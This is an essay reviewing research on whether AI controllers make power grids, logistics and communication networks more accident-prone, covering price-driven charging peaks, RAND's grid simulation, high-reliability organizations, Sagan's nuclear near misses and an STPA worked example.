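Controllers can also cause trouble by all doing the same thing. A local grid relies on its customers to use power at different times, and a shared signal can lead them to use it at the same time. An electric car on a typical German home charger draws 11 kilowatts, more than the peak load of most single-family homes. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) uses German data to simulate a neighbourhood of 100 households, where the normal peak on winter evenings was 143 kilowatts. Fifty cars that all started charging in the cheapest hour would add 550 kilowatts.

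*Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021) used real charging sessions from a pilot project to calculate what would have happened if each car had waited for a cheap rate at midnight. Demand spikes were sharper than the peaks from unmanaged charging, and on several days of one week they were significantly higher. *The overlooked price feedback* (2026), a paper on home batteries, cites a simulation in which every household had an electric car and started charging at the beginning of the cheap period. In that simulation, 34 of 56 transformers overloaded, compared with 5 under a flat rate. Staggering the start times avoided the overloads.

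Hirth found 44 studies of how electric cars that respond to prices affect local grids, and almost all reported a new peak in demand. He argues that most of the simulations exaggerate this peak. Of the 38 simulations, 34 assume that charging doesn't affect electricity prices, although millions of cars charging in the cheapest hour would raise the price in that hour. In his preferred model, the price rises with the cube of the demand left over after wind and solar power, so a 10 per cent increase in this demand raises the price by about a third. Some cars can then charge more cheaply in a different hour, so the charging spreads out.

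When Hirth gave half of the households a price-optimized car and kept prices fixed, the neighbourhood's peak demand rose by 260 per cent, even after he allowed for the extra electricity the cars used. When prices responded to the charging, it rose by only 5 per cent. The peak in power sent from homes and cars back to the grid rose by 115 per cent with fixed prices and fell by 6 per cent with responsive ones. The feedback between prices and charging stabilizes the system, although Perrow listed feedback loops among the signs of complexity.

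Hirth's result is a serious objection to the idea that shared signals necessarily overload the grid. However, it depends on electricity retailers correctly anticipating how cars will respond, and he mentions anecdotal evidence that today's retailers don't. Five of the six field studies he lists found a new peak, though one found it only under one type of tariff. His simulations also produce new peaks where car ownership is much higher than the national average, because demand on one crowded street barely affects the national price. An hourly price also cannot stop devices from all reacting to a change in frequency within seconds.

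Simple timers can cause the same problem without machine learning if many households set them to switch devices on at midnight. AI could make the problem larger by letting one company's software manage devices that households now switch on at different times. The same software could also reduce the problem by staggering the devices' starting times.

Maas recommended a variety of AI designs so that a single error would not spread through all of them. Variety would help prevent devices from acting in sync, but independently designed controllers are also the most likely to work against each other. Darius and colleagues describe both dangers in scenarios of AI agents trading in a smart grid, though they don't measure how likely either is. In one scenario, agents herd in the same direction, and in another, different kinds of agents make the market chaotic. Variety therefore probably needs common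 limits on how far and how fast each device may respond.

### Optimization that uses up spare capacity

Optimization can tighten coupling even if every controller behaves well. Take a warehouse that waits L days for a delivery and faces unpredictable daily demand. A standard rule for its safety stock, the extra goods it keeps in case demand exceeds the forecast, is

safety stock = z × σ × √L

Here σ is the typical error in the forecast of one day's demand, and z reflects how cautious the owner is. With z at 2, an error of 100 items a day and a nine-day wait, the warehouse keeps 600 extra items. If AI halves the forecast error, the rule gives only 300, and the owner saves money without running out any more often in ordinary conditions.

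Now suppose that a port closes and the delivery is late. If customers buy 200 items a day, the old safety stock would have lasted three days and the new one lasts a day and a half. The owner held the old stock against errors in forecasting demand, but it also protected customers from late deliveries, which even a perfect demand forecast would not predict. The same can happen on a power grid if its operator keeps fewer generators in reserve because forecasts have improved.

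Cutting slack is the most familiar of the three mechanisms and depends least on AI, since managers were cutting stock long before machine learning. It is also the easiest to avoid, because an owner can keep the same stock and use a better forecast to run more safely. Wolf's refinery results suggested that slack depends partly on budgets, and Maas observed that operators often trade safety against performance. Forecasting software makes it cheaper to operate with less slack, and competition or regulation affects how much remains.

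### RAND's simulation of AI-enabled grid operators

Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, tried to find out what happens as AI spreads through a grid. They published it in January 2025 as a working paper of RAND, an American research organization. The simulation has two kinds of operators. Generators pay to produce power, and load aggregators earn money by supplying it to groups of customers. The paper measures how well the whole grid is doing by

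welfare = aggregators' benefits − generators' costs − λ × |mismatch|

The mismatch is the gap between supply and demand, and λ is large enough that no operator can ignore it. The simulated grid's best welfare was close to zero.

At each step, the program cuts some operators off from the communication network at random and picks one operator to act. Unless it is cut off, that operator chooses a new level of generation or load. It picks action a, which would bring it a payoff of u(a), with probability

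Pr(a) = exp(T × u(a)) / Σ exp(T × u(b))

where the sum runs over every action b that the operator can consider. The number T controls how often it makes a poor choice. If two actions differ in payoff by 2, the operator is about 7 times as likely to choose the better one when T is 1, and about 400 times as likely when T is 3. Bad choices are rare, but they never become impossible.

In the main experiment, operators with AI could consider every possible action, while those without it could consider only actions close to their current one. Tapia and colleagues gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 operators on each side, and in another setting to six operators on one side only. They ran each setting 50 times, for 1,000 steps each time.

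With few adopters, welfare rose slowly towards zero and mostly stayed there. With more adopters it rose faster, but more of the runs later fell to about −4.5 million. Tapia and colleagues attribute these falls to rare, very bad choices. An operator with unrestricted choice can make an enormous mistake, and the next operator to act may be of the wrong kind to correct it, may have too little room to do so, or may make another mistake. Operators without AI steadied the grid because they could make only small mistakes, which others could easily offset. RAND, in an article about its energy research, instead attributes the falls to operators without AI struggling to make sense of the others' unexpected moves. The working paper's explanation is better, because its model does not represent operators' understanding.

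The researchers then limited the adopters to actions near their present one and left their other advantages in place. The runs settled at about −970,000, far better than −4.5 million but worse than the averages of about −15,000 with one or three adopters on each side, so the restriction had a drawback.

They also separately tested the advantages of acting more often, losing the network connection less often, and having a higher T, which led to fewer poor choices. None of these produced the fall. The result for frequent action counts against the claim, prominent in Maas's paper, that speed is the danger. In this model, the size of the moves operators could make mattered more.

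It is not decisive, though, because only one operator acts at each step. Faster decisions therefore mean more turns, and the second operator to respond to a deviation always sees what the first did, so the instability in the example of the two voltage controllers cannot occur. Tapia and colleagues also varied the advantages one at a time, so their published results do not show what happens when operators have both greater speed and unrestricted choice.

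The study has other serious limitations. It has not been peer reviewed, and it could not fully reproduce the published model it builds on. Its version had a peak near zero that the original lacked, and some runs fell to the same −4.5 million before it distinguished operators with AI from those without. Every operator in the original model can consider every action, so these falls are consistent with the main result. But they also suggest that the cause is unrestricted choice combined with random error, whether or not the operator uses AI.

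The description of the settings is also inconsistent. The same graph is described as showing three adopters on each side in one place and six in another, and an appendix lists 11 and 13 adopters where the method specifies 10 and 12. The results therefore can't reliably show how many adopters are too many. The model also has no overloaded lines or cascading failures, so a fall to −4.5 million represents a badly run market and may not correspond to a blackout. Tapia and colleagues describe their findings as suggestive and specific to this model. They recommend limiting what AI can do, keeping human oversight and using AI mainly in less critical positions. This is sensible advice, though the simulation adds only modest support for it.

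### Power grids

Perrow already counted power grids as tightly coupled, so the main question is how much complexity AI adds. Local grids are more exposed to added complexity than the high-voltage network, because software from several companies may control batteries, chargers and heating on the same street, and each company may not know what the others' programs will do.

AI can also loosen a grid's coupling. Forecasting a shortage two hours ahead gives operators time to bring in reserves. When RAND modelled a bitterly cold week in Europe, software that trimmed the heating and cooling of commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 per cent. Software that shifted demand to cheaper hours had little effect on prices but improved reserves and prevented sharp fluctuations. AI control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

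These benefits and the danger of synchronized demand both come from the ability to shift consumption. The grid has more slack if an operator can count on thousands of buildings to reduce their use at different moments, but it has a new peak if they all return to full power at once. AI seems likely to make local grids more complex, and it could either tighten or loosen their coupling. A local grid that becomes more complex and keeps little slack would move into the accident-prone quadrant.

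### Logistics

Logistics starts out much safer, if Perrow's post office is a fair guide. Learned software makes warehouse robots' movements harder to predict, but a traffic jam inside one building is visible and doesn't spread beyond it.

The greater risk arises across companies if many use similar software to cut stock and choose the cheapest supplier, because they may have few spare goods and depend on the same factory without knowing it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of how a minor disruption to a highly optimized global supply chain could cause rapid, cascading failures. It gives no measurements, so the evidence for logistics is thinner than for car charging or radio networks. Software that quickly finds another carrier or supplier would have the opposite effect, because it adds the substitutes that Perrow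 associated with loose coupling. AI probably makes logistics somewhat more complex, and more tightly coupled where owners reduce their stock, but most logistics should remain outside the accident-prone quadrant.

### Communication networks

The argument about complexity is strongest for communication networks, because xApps, the programs that run on the network's controller, can conflict indirectly. The controller is also tightly coupled, since these programs can act too fast for a person to intervene.

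Coupling between the network and its users is looser. A phone that loses one cell can often connect to another, a dropped call can be repeated, and a program that steers traffic away from crowded cells creates slack. The operator can also switch off a troublesome xApp and return to conventional settings, if someone can work out which program is responsible. An open radio network with several learned programs may therefore belong in the accident-prone quadrant by its structure, even though most of its failures would do little harm. The harm would be greater where a power company or an emergency service depends on that network with no other way to communicate.

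## The case that well-run organizations can keep such systems safe

Perrow's theory predicts accidents in well-run systems as well as careless ones, so an organization that runs a complex, tightly coupled system for decades without a disaster is hard to reconcile with it. In the mid-1980s, three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, began to study organizations that seemed to fit this description. They chose air traffic control, the US Navy's aircraft carriers and the grid control of Pacific Gas & Electric, a California utility. Researchers now use the term high-reliability organization for one that runs a hazardous system with far fewer serious failures than its hazards would suggest. High-reliability theory attributes the difference to how people organize their work.

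### Landing aircraft at sea

The carriers were the most extreme of the three cases. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes crews who land jets on a short, moving deck among fuel and live weapons. About half the officers leave each year, and almost the whole crew changes every forty months or so. No two ships are quite alike, and probably nobody in the Navy knows every task that flight operations involve.

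A landing jet hooks a cable stretched across an aircraft carrier's deck, and an engine below brakes the cable. The crew must set four of these engines for the weight and speed of each aircraft. Too heavy a setting can tear the hook off the plane, and too light a setting can let the plane roll off the end of the deck. Separate teams set the engines by hand, two other stations repeat the settings aloud, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening. Experienced listeners pay little attention to the words but react almost at once when something departs from the routine.

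By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had handled 250,000 of these landings, which took about a million settings. The ship had no record of losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting. Experienced crew members thought the entire fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years, and from this Rochlin and his colleagues estimated an error rate of about one in a million. The estimate relies partly on memory, and the Navy kept no record of errors that someone caught in time.

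The ships also kept spare capacity in their crews. Many units normally worked below their limit, so they could take over another unit's tasks, and most officers could do several jobs besides their own. This differs from the backup equipment that Perrow distrusted, because a trained person can notice something odd and adapt. Maintaining this capacity also costs money. When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish its training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers judged the risks visibly higher.

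The study has no comparison group of badly run carriers, so it cannot show which of these practices accounted for the carriers' reliability. The "high reliability" also describes the flight deck more than the whole ship. The *Enterprise* ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, and Rochlin and colleagues thought this might be partly because two normally separate exercises had been combined. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, concedes that the parts of organizations covered by the original studies were not necessarily representative of the whole.

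### Who gives the orders

Perrow argued that a complex, tightly coupled system needs local freedom and central command at the same time, and that an organization can hardly provide both. The flight deck of an aircraft carrier suggests that an organization can. The Navy has a steep hierarchy, yet even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck has a duty to stop flight operations if he sees danger, without asking permission. His superiors may review his judgement later, but they don't punish him for being wrong.

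La Porte and Paula Consolini generalized this observation in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991). They found that the same organization used different patterns of authority at different times. In quiet periods, staff follow rank and written procedure. When the workload peaks, rank matters less and whoever is best at the task makes the decisions. In a recognized emergency, people take up roles they have rehearsed. On this account, Perrow was right that centralized and decentralized authority conflict, but he overlooked the possibility that an organization could switch between them.

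Staff can switch to the right pattern only if they recognize what kind of situation they are in, and at Three Mile Island it took about two hours for anyone to do so. They can also rehearse only the emergencies that somebody has imagined. An aircraft carrier can usually stop landing planes for a few minutes while its crew discusses a problem, but a grid operator must keep supply and demand balanced continuously. For an AI-managed grid, the nearest equivalent to pausing landings would be a duty to switch off the learned controller and return to conventional control, which helps only if the conventional controls are ready to take over.

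Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the case studies into five principles in 1999, and Weick and Sutcliffe made them popular in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001):

- Preoccupation with failure. Staff report every mistake and study near misses, and they treat a long quiet spell as a reason to look harder.
- Reluctance to simplify. People with different training examine the same event, so that the first plausible explanation does not settle the matter.
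- Sensitivity to operations. Some people always keep a detailed picture of what the system is doing now.
- Commitment to resilience. Teams practise recovering from surprises, including ones for which no procedure exists.
- Deference to expertise. In a crisis, decisions move to the people who understand the problem, whatever their rank.

Each of these would have helped at Three Mile Island, where operators dismissed correct readings as instrument faults. But the principles come from organizations that the researchers had already judged reliable. Many organizations that later had disasters may have had some of the same habits, which researchers could not discover by studying only successes.

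### California's grid operator in the crisis of 2000 and 2001

The evidence closest to modern infrastructure comes from the California Independent System Operator, which lacked most of the advantages of an aircraft carrier. Before California opened its electricity industry to competition in the late 1990s, utilities owned both power stations and wires, and could order their own plants to run. The new operator had to balance the grid with power stations that belonged to other companies, some of which gained when electricity was scarce. *High Reliability and the Management of Critical Infrastructures* (Schulman, Roe and colleagues, 2004) examines how organizations with conflicting interests could provide highly reliable service without continuous command and control.

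Emery Roe and Paul Schulman set out their answer in *High Reliability Management* (2008), after long observation of the operator's control room. They described the dispatchers' situation with two variables, volatility and options. Volatility is how much conditions change in ways the dispatchers can't predict or control. Options are the means they have to restore the balance, such as spare generation, imports and alternative routes for power. Together, the two variables define four modes of performance.

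| Mode | Volatility | Options | What dispatchers do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just in case | Low | Many | Hold ample reserves and follow routine | Complacency |
| Just in time | High | Many | Put together whatever resources suit the moment | Misjudgement under pressure |
| Just for now | High | Few | Patch one problem at a time | A patch creates the next problem |
| Just this way | Low, because the operator forces it down | Few | Impose a single response, such as rolling blackouts | Others fail to comply |

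Suppose demand on a hot afternoon runs 1,000 megawatts above the forecast. In just-in-time mode, a dispatcher might ask for more hydroelectric power, buy imports from a neighbouring state or persuade a plant to postpone its maintenance. If one of these fails, the dispatcher can use another. In just-for-now mode, there may be only one line left to import power, and using it could overload equipment elsewhere. Roe and Schulman regarded this as the mode dispatchers most want to leave. They can leave it by ordering blackouts in some districts, which reduces demand and makes the rest of the grid predictable again.

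Dispatchers had to keep frequency and line loadings within set bands, and they improvised to do so, using informal deals, telephone calls and experience. Roe (2013), in *Making the Most of Mess*, names three skills behind this work: recognizing patterns across the whole system, imagining what might happen next in the particular case, and turning the two into reliable service. He argues that design alone can't make service reliable, because every general rule needs adjusting to local conditions.

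The results were better than the crisis's reputation suggests. De Bruijne and van Eeten report in *Systems that Should Have Failed* that rolling blackouts occurred on eight days and lasted 27 hours in all. Customers lost no more electricity than the state's homes would use in one hour, which was within the utilities' normal range before competition. The Dutch mobile phone company KPN Mobile had a similar record. Between 1996 and 2001, its number of customers grew sevenfold, the share of calls that went through rose steadily, and incidents that affected customers increased by only half.

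De Bruijne and van Eeten see these results as a problem for both theories, since both imply that reliability should suffer when many competing firms replace one integrated company. They found that dispatchers had come to rely less on long-term planning and written procedure, and more on improvisation in the last minutes before a shortage. Operators also experimented on the live system and gradually redefined what counted as reliable, practices that helped but would alarm a traditional engineer.

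The redefinition makes the record harder to interpret. Other measures, including the number of overloaded high-voltage lines, showed that the grid was running closer to failure. A record of continuous service can hide a shrinking safety margin, and skilled dispatchers make this more likely because they prevent the blackouts that would reveal it. Skill also can't replace missing supply. In August 2020 the same operator ordered two rounds of blackouts, its first in almost two decades, which affected about 490,000 and 320,000 customers. Demand had exceeded forecasts, wind and solar output had fluctuated, and neighbouring states could send less power than usual.

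The four modes are useful for judging AI tools. A better forecast lowers volatility. Software that can draw on thousands of batteries adds options, while software that trims reserves to save money removes them. Installing all three could leave the control room in a better or worse mode, so the test is how many ways dispatchers have to restore the balance between supply and demand on a bad day.

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

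Scott Sagan, whose work on nuclear near misses Perrow had welcomed, designed *The Limits of Safety* (1993) as a test of both theories. He chose the American nuclear arsenal because high-reliability theory seemed most likely to hold there, which made it a hard case for Perrow. The armed forces had money, discipline and an overwhelming reason to avoid an accident, and no weapon had ever accidentally caused a nuclear explosion.

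Sagan found many dangerous incidents in the archives. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba towards Florida. Someone had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. The predicted time of impact passed without an explosion, and the commanders concluded the warning was false.

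In another case, the Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, as a backup, so that if communications failed, the crew could check whether the base still existed. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion there, Sagan pointed out, would have looked like the Soviet attack the bomber was watching for, so the extra safeguard had created a new route to the disaster it was supposed to prevent.

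He concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. The armed forces had the features that high-reliability theorists recommend, including backups, strict training and leaders who cared about safety, but these had not prevented the incidents. The organizations had also learned less from the incidents than the theory would suggest, because officers had reasons to conceal embarrassing mistakes or to interpret them as proof that the safeguards worked.

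In his 1994 reply, *A Strawman Speaks Up*, La Porte objected that Sagan had presented the Berkeley research as a much more optimistic theory than the researchers held. He said they had described how a few organizations achieved unusual safety records, and had never promised that good management could eliminate accidents. He also thought their work complemented normal accident theory more than it competed with it. Perrow disagreed in the same journal. He thought people had to choose between believing that enough effort can make these systems virtually free of accidents and believing that some accidents will happen however hard people try. He also thought the Berkeley group had paid too little attention to power and to the pressure to produce.

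La Porte's reply is fair to what the group wrote, but it leaves less to disagree about. If the claim is only that some organizations do much better than others, Perrow can accept it, since he agreed that training and care help up to a point. Sagan's evidence does not fully settle the dispute either, because every incident he found ended without an accidental war. Perrow's supporters can attribute that to luck, while a high-reliability theorist can attribute it to people who noticed that something was wrong and stopped, and the radar case is consistent with both explanations.

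Air traffic control has the same ambiguity. Rochlin and colleagues note that civil controllers deliberately stay far from the limits of safety, for example by keeping aircraft five miles apart. Both accounts imply that an organization is safer if it keeps this slack. A high-reliability theorist would call it good practice, while Perrow would say it makes the system more loosely coupled and so takes it out of the class of systems he was worried about.

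In 2009, Samir Shrivastava, Karan Sonpar and Federica Pazzaglia argued in the journal *Human Relations* that high-reliability theory and normal accident theory seem to conflict because they cover different periods in the course of an accident. High-reliability theory mostly concerns the long period when staff can still catch errors and stop them from combining, while normal accident theory mostly concerns what happens after several failures have combined faster than anyone can understand them.

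This division is sensible, but Shrivastava and his colleagues admitted that it leaves a deeper problem, since neither theory is easy to refute. Perrow's supporters can say that a dangerous plant with no accidents hasn't had one yet, and admirers of a supposedly reliable organization that has an accident can say that it had stopped being reliable. The reconciliation also doesn't specify how long the first period lasts, and for a learned controller that acts in milliseconds it may be too short for people to catch anything.

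### People and learned controllers in one organization

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich applied the theory to AI in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). He observes that every AI system is deployed by a human organization. He argues that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI together must function as a high-reliability organization, however good the software is by itself.

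He translates the five principles into requirements for software. An AI system should monitor itself, the people it works with and its surroundings for anomalies and near misses. To apply the principle of reluctance to simplify, it should combine several different models so that no single model's error decides the outcome. People must be able to predict what it will do. It should replan as conditions change instead of following a fixed policy, so that people can improvise with it. It should also estimate what it and each member of staff are good at and send problems to the right person.

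Dietterich also concludes that people should not deploy AI where the organization around it cannot be highly reliable. He gives the example of face recognition by police in South Wales, which in 15 deployments found 234 people with outstanding warrants but also produced 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of the alarms were wrong. Staff with time to check each alarm could cope with that error rate, but an officer with a body camera, facing someone he believes to be armed, could not. Similarly, a dispatcher in a control room has time to check a doubtful forecast for tomorrow, but not a correction that an automated controller makes in half a second.

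His last proposal is more doubtful. He wants AI to monitor the human team for overconfidence, complacency and similar faults, with the power to halt operations when it finds them. This would give the software the same authority as the sailor on the flight deck. A mistaken halt on a carrier delays operations by a few minutes, but on a grid it could cause the disturbance it was meant to prevent. Perrow would add that a monitor with the power to stop everything is one more part that can fail. The paper is a short statement of principles and tests none of them.

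The carrier study gives two reasons to think the theory applies only in part to AI-managed infrastructure. First, the listeners on the ship could catch a wrong setting because they knew roughly what the right one was. If nobody can say in advance what a learned controller should do in an unusual situation, even a dozen attentive people may have nothing to compare its decision with. Second, the same problem makes it difficult to defer to expertise. The controller may predict better than anyone on staff on most days, but colleagues can't question it as they would a veteran dispatcher, and its average accuracy doesn't show whether it is reliable in the present emergency.

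The other reason is that some of what operators know never reaches a database. The carrier *Carl Vinson* tried to introduce a computer system called ZOG, which would have worked as intended only if someone had entered almost every detail of how the ship operated. Rochlin and colleagues considered that nearly impossible without a special effort to collect the information, since much of it existed only in the crew's habits. A modern model can learn from data without those entries. But if Californian dispatchers kept the power on through phone calls and informal favours, a model trained on meter readings and market prices would have data on the outcomes but not on much of what produced them.

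The Navy was cautious about new technology. It adopted innovations eagerly when they clearly improved both reliability and effectiveness, usually after a unit had demonstrated the improvement at sea. Otherwise, it kept its grease pencils and hand-set dials. By this standard, the slow adoption of AI that the Texas grid operator ERCOT describes is partly a strength.

### When every firm is careful at once

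Financial trading is one of the few settings where researchers can study high-reliability practices in organizations that already run fast closed-loop software. Bo Hee Min and Christian Borch did so in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (2022), using documents, 189 interviews with market participants and fieldwork inside one trading firm. They judged automated markets to be interactively complex and tightly coupled, and saw signs of this in events such as the flash crash of 2010. They also found that high-reliability practices could help a firm control its own technological risks.

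More importantly, they find that these practices can make the whole market less stable. It is prudent for one firm to stop its software when prices move strangely, but if many firms do so at once, buyers and sellers disappear just when others need them, and prices move even more violently.

Infrastructure could have the same problem wherever many owners share one network. For example, 200,000 home batteries that each supply 5 kilowatts provide 1,000 megawatts in total. A cautious manufacturer might program them to disconnect whenever their readings look abnormal, to protect the customer and the equipment. If a disturbance made all the readings abnormal at once, the grid would lose the equivalent of a large power station within seconds. Computing loads of this size have already dropped off the grid together, at the data centres that alarmed the North American reliability regulator in 2026.

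High-reliability theory has little to offer here unless somebody is responsible for the whole network. Pacific Gas & Electric once had that responsibility in its own territory, and California's grid operator inherited much of it. Nobody has the same overview of batteries and chargers from dozens of companies. In their work on trading, Min and Borch recommend both better practice inside firms and measures against the risks that arise between them. The problem is more serious for grids, because a grid operator can't suspend a grid the way an exchange can suspend a market.

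### How much a clean record proves

Supporters of a learned controller will point to its record, as supporters of the carriers did. Suppose that accidents happen independently at a constant rate of r per system per year. The chance of seeing none in n system-years is about e^(−rn). The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of r at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

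A controller that has run for ten years without an accident could therefore still have an accident rate of up to 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 a year takes about 3,000 system-years without an accident, or roughly 4,700 system-years if one accident occurs.

The carriers could demonstrate their safety much more easily, because their crews repeated the same task hundreds of times a day. A million settings without the loss of an aircraft put the upper bound on the loss rate at about three in a million, which is consistent with the rate of about one in a million that Rochlin and colleagues estimated for the whole fleet. System accidents don't repeat in this way, since each arises from a different combination of failures.

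A company could reach 3,000 system-years in 30 years by running 100 copies of a controller. But the copies have the same faults, and those in one region face the same weather. If the controller mishandles a kind of cold spell that comes once in twenty years, 100 copies could run for five mild years and accumulate 500 system-years without encountering one. The formula would give an upper bound of 0.6 per cent a year, although all 100 might fail in the next such cold spell.

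Retraining weakens the record further. An engineer can rely on a relay's past performance because next year's relay will follow the same rule. A substantially retrained controller may respond differently in the rare conditions that matter. If the company retrains its 100 controllers every year and counts each version as new, no version accumulates more than 100 system-years, and the bound never falls below 3 per cent a year. Counting each version as new is too strict if most of the behaviour carries over. The company can check how much does by running the new version on old data, but this is of little use for checking its response to combinations that nobody has seen.

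Near misses could provide evidence sooner, which is a practical reason for the preoccupation with failure that Weick and Sutcliffe recommend. If near misses are 100 times as common as accidents, then 30 system-years without a near miss suggest an accident rate below one in 1,000 per system-year. This calculation assumes that the ratio of near misses to accidents stays the same, but retraining can change that too, for instance by removing the small errors that used to serve as warnings to staff while leaving a rare large one.

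## The case for treating accidents as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as a control problem. In her view, they happen when the people and machines that should keep a system within safe limits do not. She considers safety a property of the whole system, and a system can kill people even when every part works as specified, so she would not accept a controller's record of fault-free service as proof of safety. Her model of how accidents happen is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which is the basis for a hazard analysis method called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis).

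### Accidents in which no part fails

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander as an example. The lander's software had to stop the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs registered the ground. Unfolding the legs also produced brief false signals, which engineers expected but the software's requirements did not mention. The software treated these signals as a landing and stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface, even though the legs, sensors and software all did what their specifications required.

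A less serious case occurred on car ferries in Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the device, and the cars were stuck on board until enough tow trucks arrived.

STAMP describes such accidents in terms of safety constraints, which are conditions the system must always meet, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Controllers enforce these constraints by sending commands and receiving feedback. A controller can be a person, a program, a company's management or a regulator. Each one needs a process model, which represents the state of whatever it controls, and accidents often happen when that model is wrong. For example, the lander's software had registered a landing that had not happened, and the operators at Three Mile Island believed an open valve was shut.

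Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, apply the model to whole organizations. They simulated NASA's programme for returning to the Moon and found that pressure to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because engineers had to redo more of their work. The pressure also made the design much less safe. These results come from a simulation, though NASA's managers reportedly found them surprising and persuasive.

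### What Leveson holds against Perrow

Leveson and her co-authors credit Perrow with identifying complexity and coupling as sources of risk, but object that he classified whole industries, although engineers decide how complex and tightly coupled each design will be. For example, Perrow put space missions in the accident-prone quadrant, but spacecraft designers favour conservative, loosely coupled designs. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred a system's coupling partly from a rough idea of how often it had accidents, the circular reasoning Hopkins complained about.

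Their argument from accident rates is weaker. They point out that no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and that airliners rarely crash, while mines, refineries and chemical plants are dangerous despite being low on Perrow's chart. But Perrow was predicting system accidents, and a mine roof collapse is usually a component failure. He also put chemical plants in the accident-prone quadrant, so the plants' poor record supports his theory.

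The two sides mostly agree about backup equipment. The space shuttle Challenger had a second rubber seal behind the first, and the failure of the first led to the failure of the second. Having a backup had also made managers more confident about launching in the cold. Leveson and colleagues accept Perrow's point that such backups add complexity, and they rank backups among the least effective and most expensive safety measures. Engineers can instead remove a dangerous material, loosen the coupling or shape two plugs so that nobody can connect them wrongly. Perrow could welcome these changes, since he wanted risky systems redesigned. The remaining disagreement is over how much redesign owners will pay for, and Leveson and her colleagues admit that simple, loosely coupled designs are often less efficient.

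### Reliability and safety

Their main criticism is that both rival theories confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it meets its specification over time, while safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while poisoning its neighbours. Before the Chernobyl accident, engineers had calculated that reactors of that design would average 10,000 years between failures.

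The distinction affects how engineers try to prevent accidents. Better parts and more spares are the obvious remedies if accidents come from failures, but neither would have saved the Mars lander, because a second copy of the software would have stopped the engines at the same moment.

Perrow counted design and procedures among the things that can fail, so he could call the missing requirement a design failure. Much of the disagreement would then be about words, but a real difference would remain, because he defined a system accident as several failures interacting, and the lander accident required only one omission.

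High-reliability theorists can say that they never meant the reliability of parts. Rochlin and colleagues studied organizations that avoided disasters, which is close to what Leveson means by safety. Her criticism fits the research on California's grid better. In that research, reliability meant uninterrupted supply, and the grid had an impressive supply record while more of its lines were overloaded.

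Leveson and colleagues also doubt that the lessons of aircraft carriers apply elsewhere. The carriers had stable technology, crews who understood nearly all of it, and peacetime missions that could wait for better weather. A sailor's authority was also only to stop a landing, which is almost always safe on a carrier. It may not be at a busy airport, where pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. California's dispatchers are the best counterexample, because they kept the power on despite great uncertainty and conflicting commercial interests. But they could see the state of the whole grid, which Leveson thinks people need to do before they depart from procedure.

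### STPA on a street with rooftop solar

STPA has four steps, and a small invented example shows how they work. A cable runs from a transformer to a street of houses with solar panels. A learned controller has to keep the voltage at every house between 207 and 253 volts, the usual European limits. If all the houses are treated as if they stood at the far end of the cable, the voltage there is roughly

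V = Vₜ + R × P / 230

Vₜ is the voltage at the transformer, R is the resistance of the cable in ohms, and P is the power in watts that the street sends back to the grid. P is negative when the street draws power. Let Vₜ be 240 volts and R be 0.2 ohms. On a sunny afternoon the panels produce 55 kilowatts and the houses use 35, partly to charge cars. The street exports the other 20 kilowatts, which raises the voltage at the far end to about 257 volts, which is too high.

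The controller can lower the transformer's output by 6 volts with a switch called a tap changer. It can also charge a battery at the end of the street or reduce the solar inverters' output. The inverters, which convert the panels' current for household use, disconnect automatically if the voltage stays too high.

**Losses and hazards.** The analyst first asks the people affected which losses they cannot accept. In this case they are injury, damaged equipment and lost supply. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. There are three main ones here:

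- H1: the voltage at some house is outside 207 to 253 volts.
- H2: the cable or transformer carries more current than it can stand.
- H3: a section of line stays live after the control room has disconnected it, so that it could electrocute a repair worker.

"The tap changer jams" would not belong on this list of hazards because it is a cause. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming causes too early makes analysts overlook others. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the voltage at every house must stay between 207 and 253 volts".

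**Control structure.** The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what. The control room sets limits for the learned controller and can switch it off. The controller commands the tap changer, the battery and the inverters, and receives readings from household meters every five minutes. The engineers above the controller train it and see its performance reports. The diagram also shows that the inverters' automatic disconnection acts on the same voltage as the controller, although the two do not communicate.

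A control action can be unsafe in four ways, and the analyst looks for contexts in which each could lead to a hazard.

| Type | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing command | The controller does nothing while the street exports 20 kilowatts | About 257 volts (H1) |
| Harmful command | It discharges the battery into a line under repair | The line is live (H3) |
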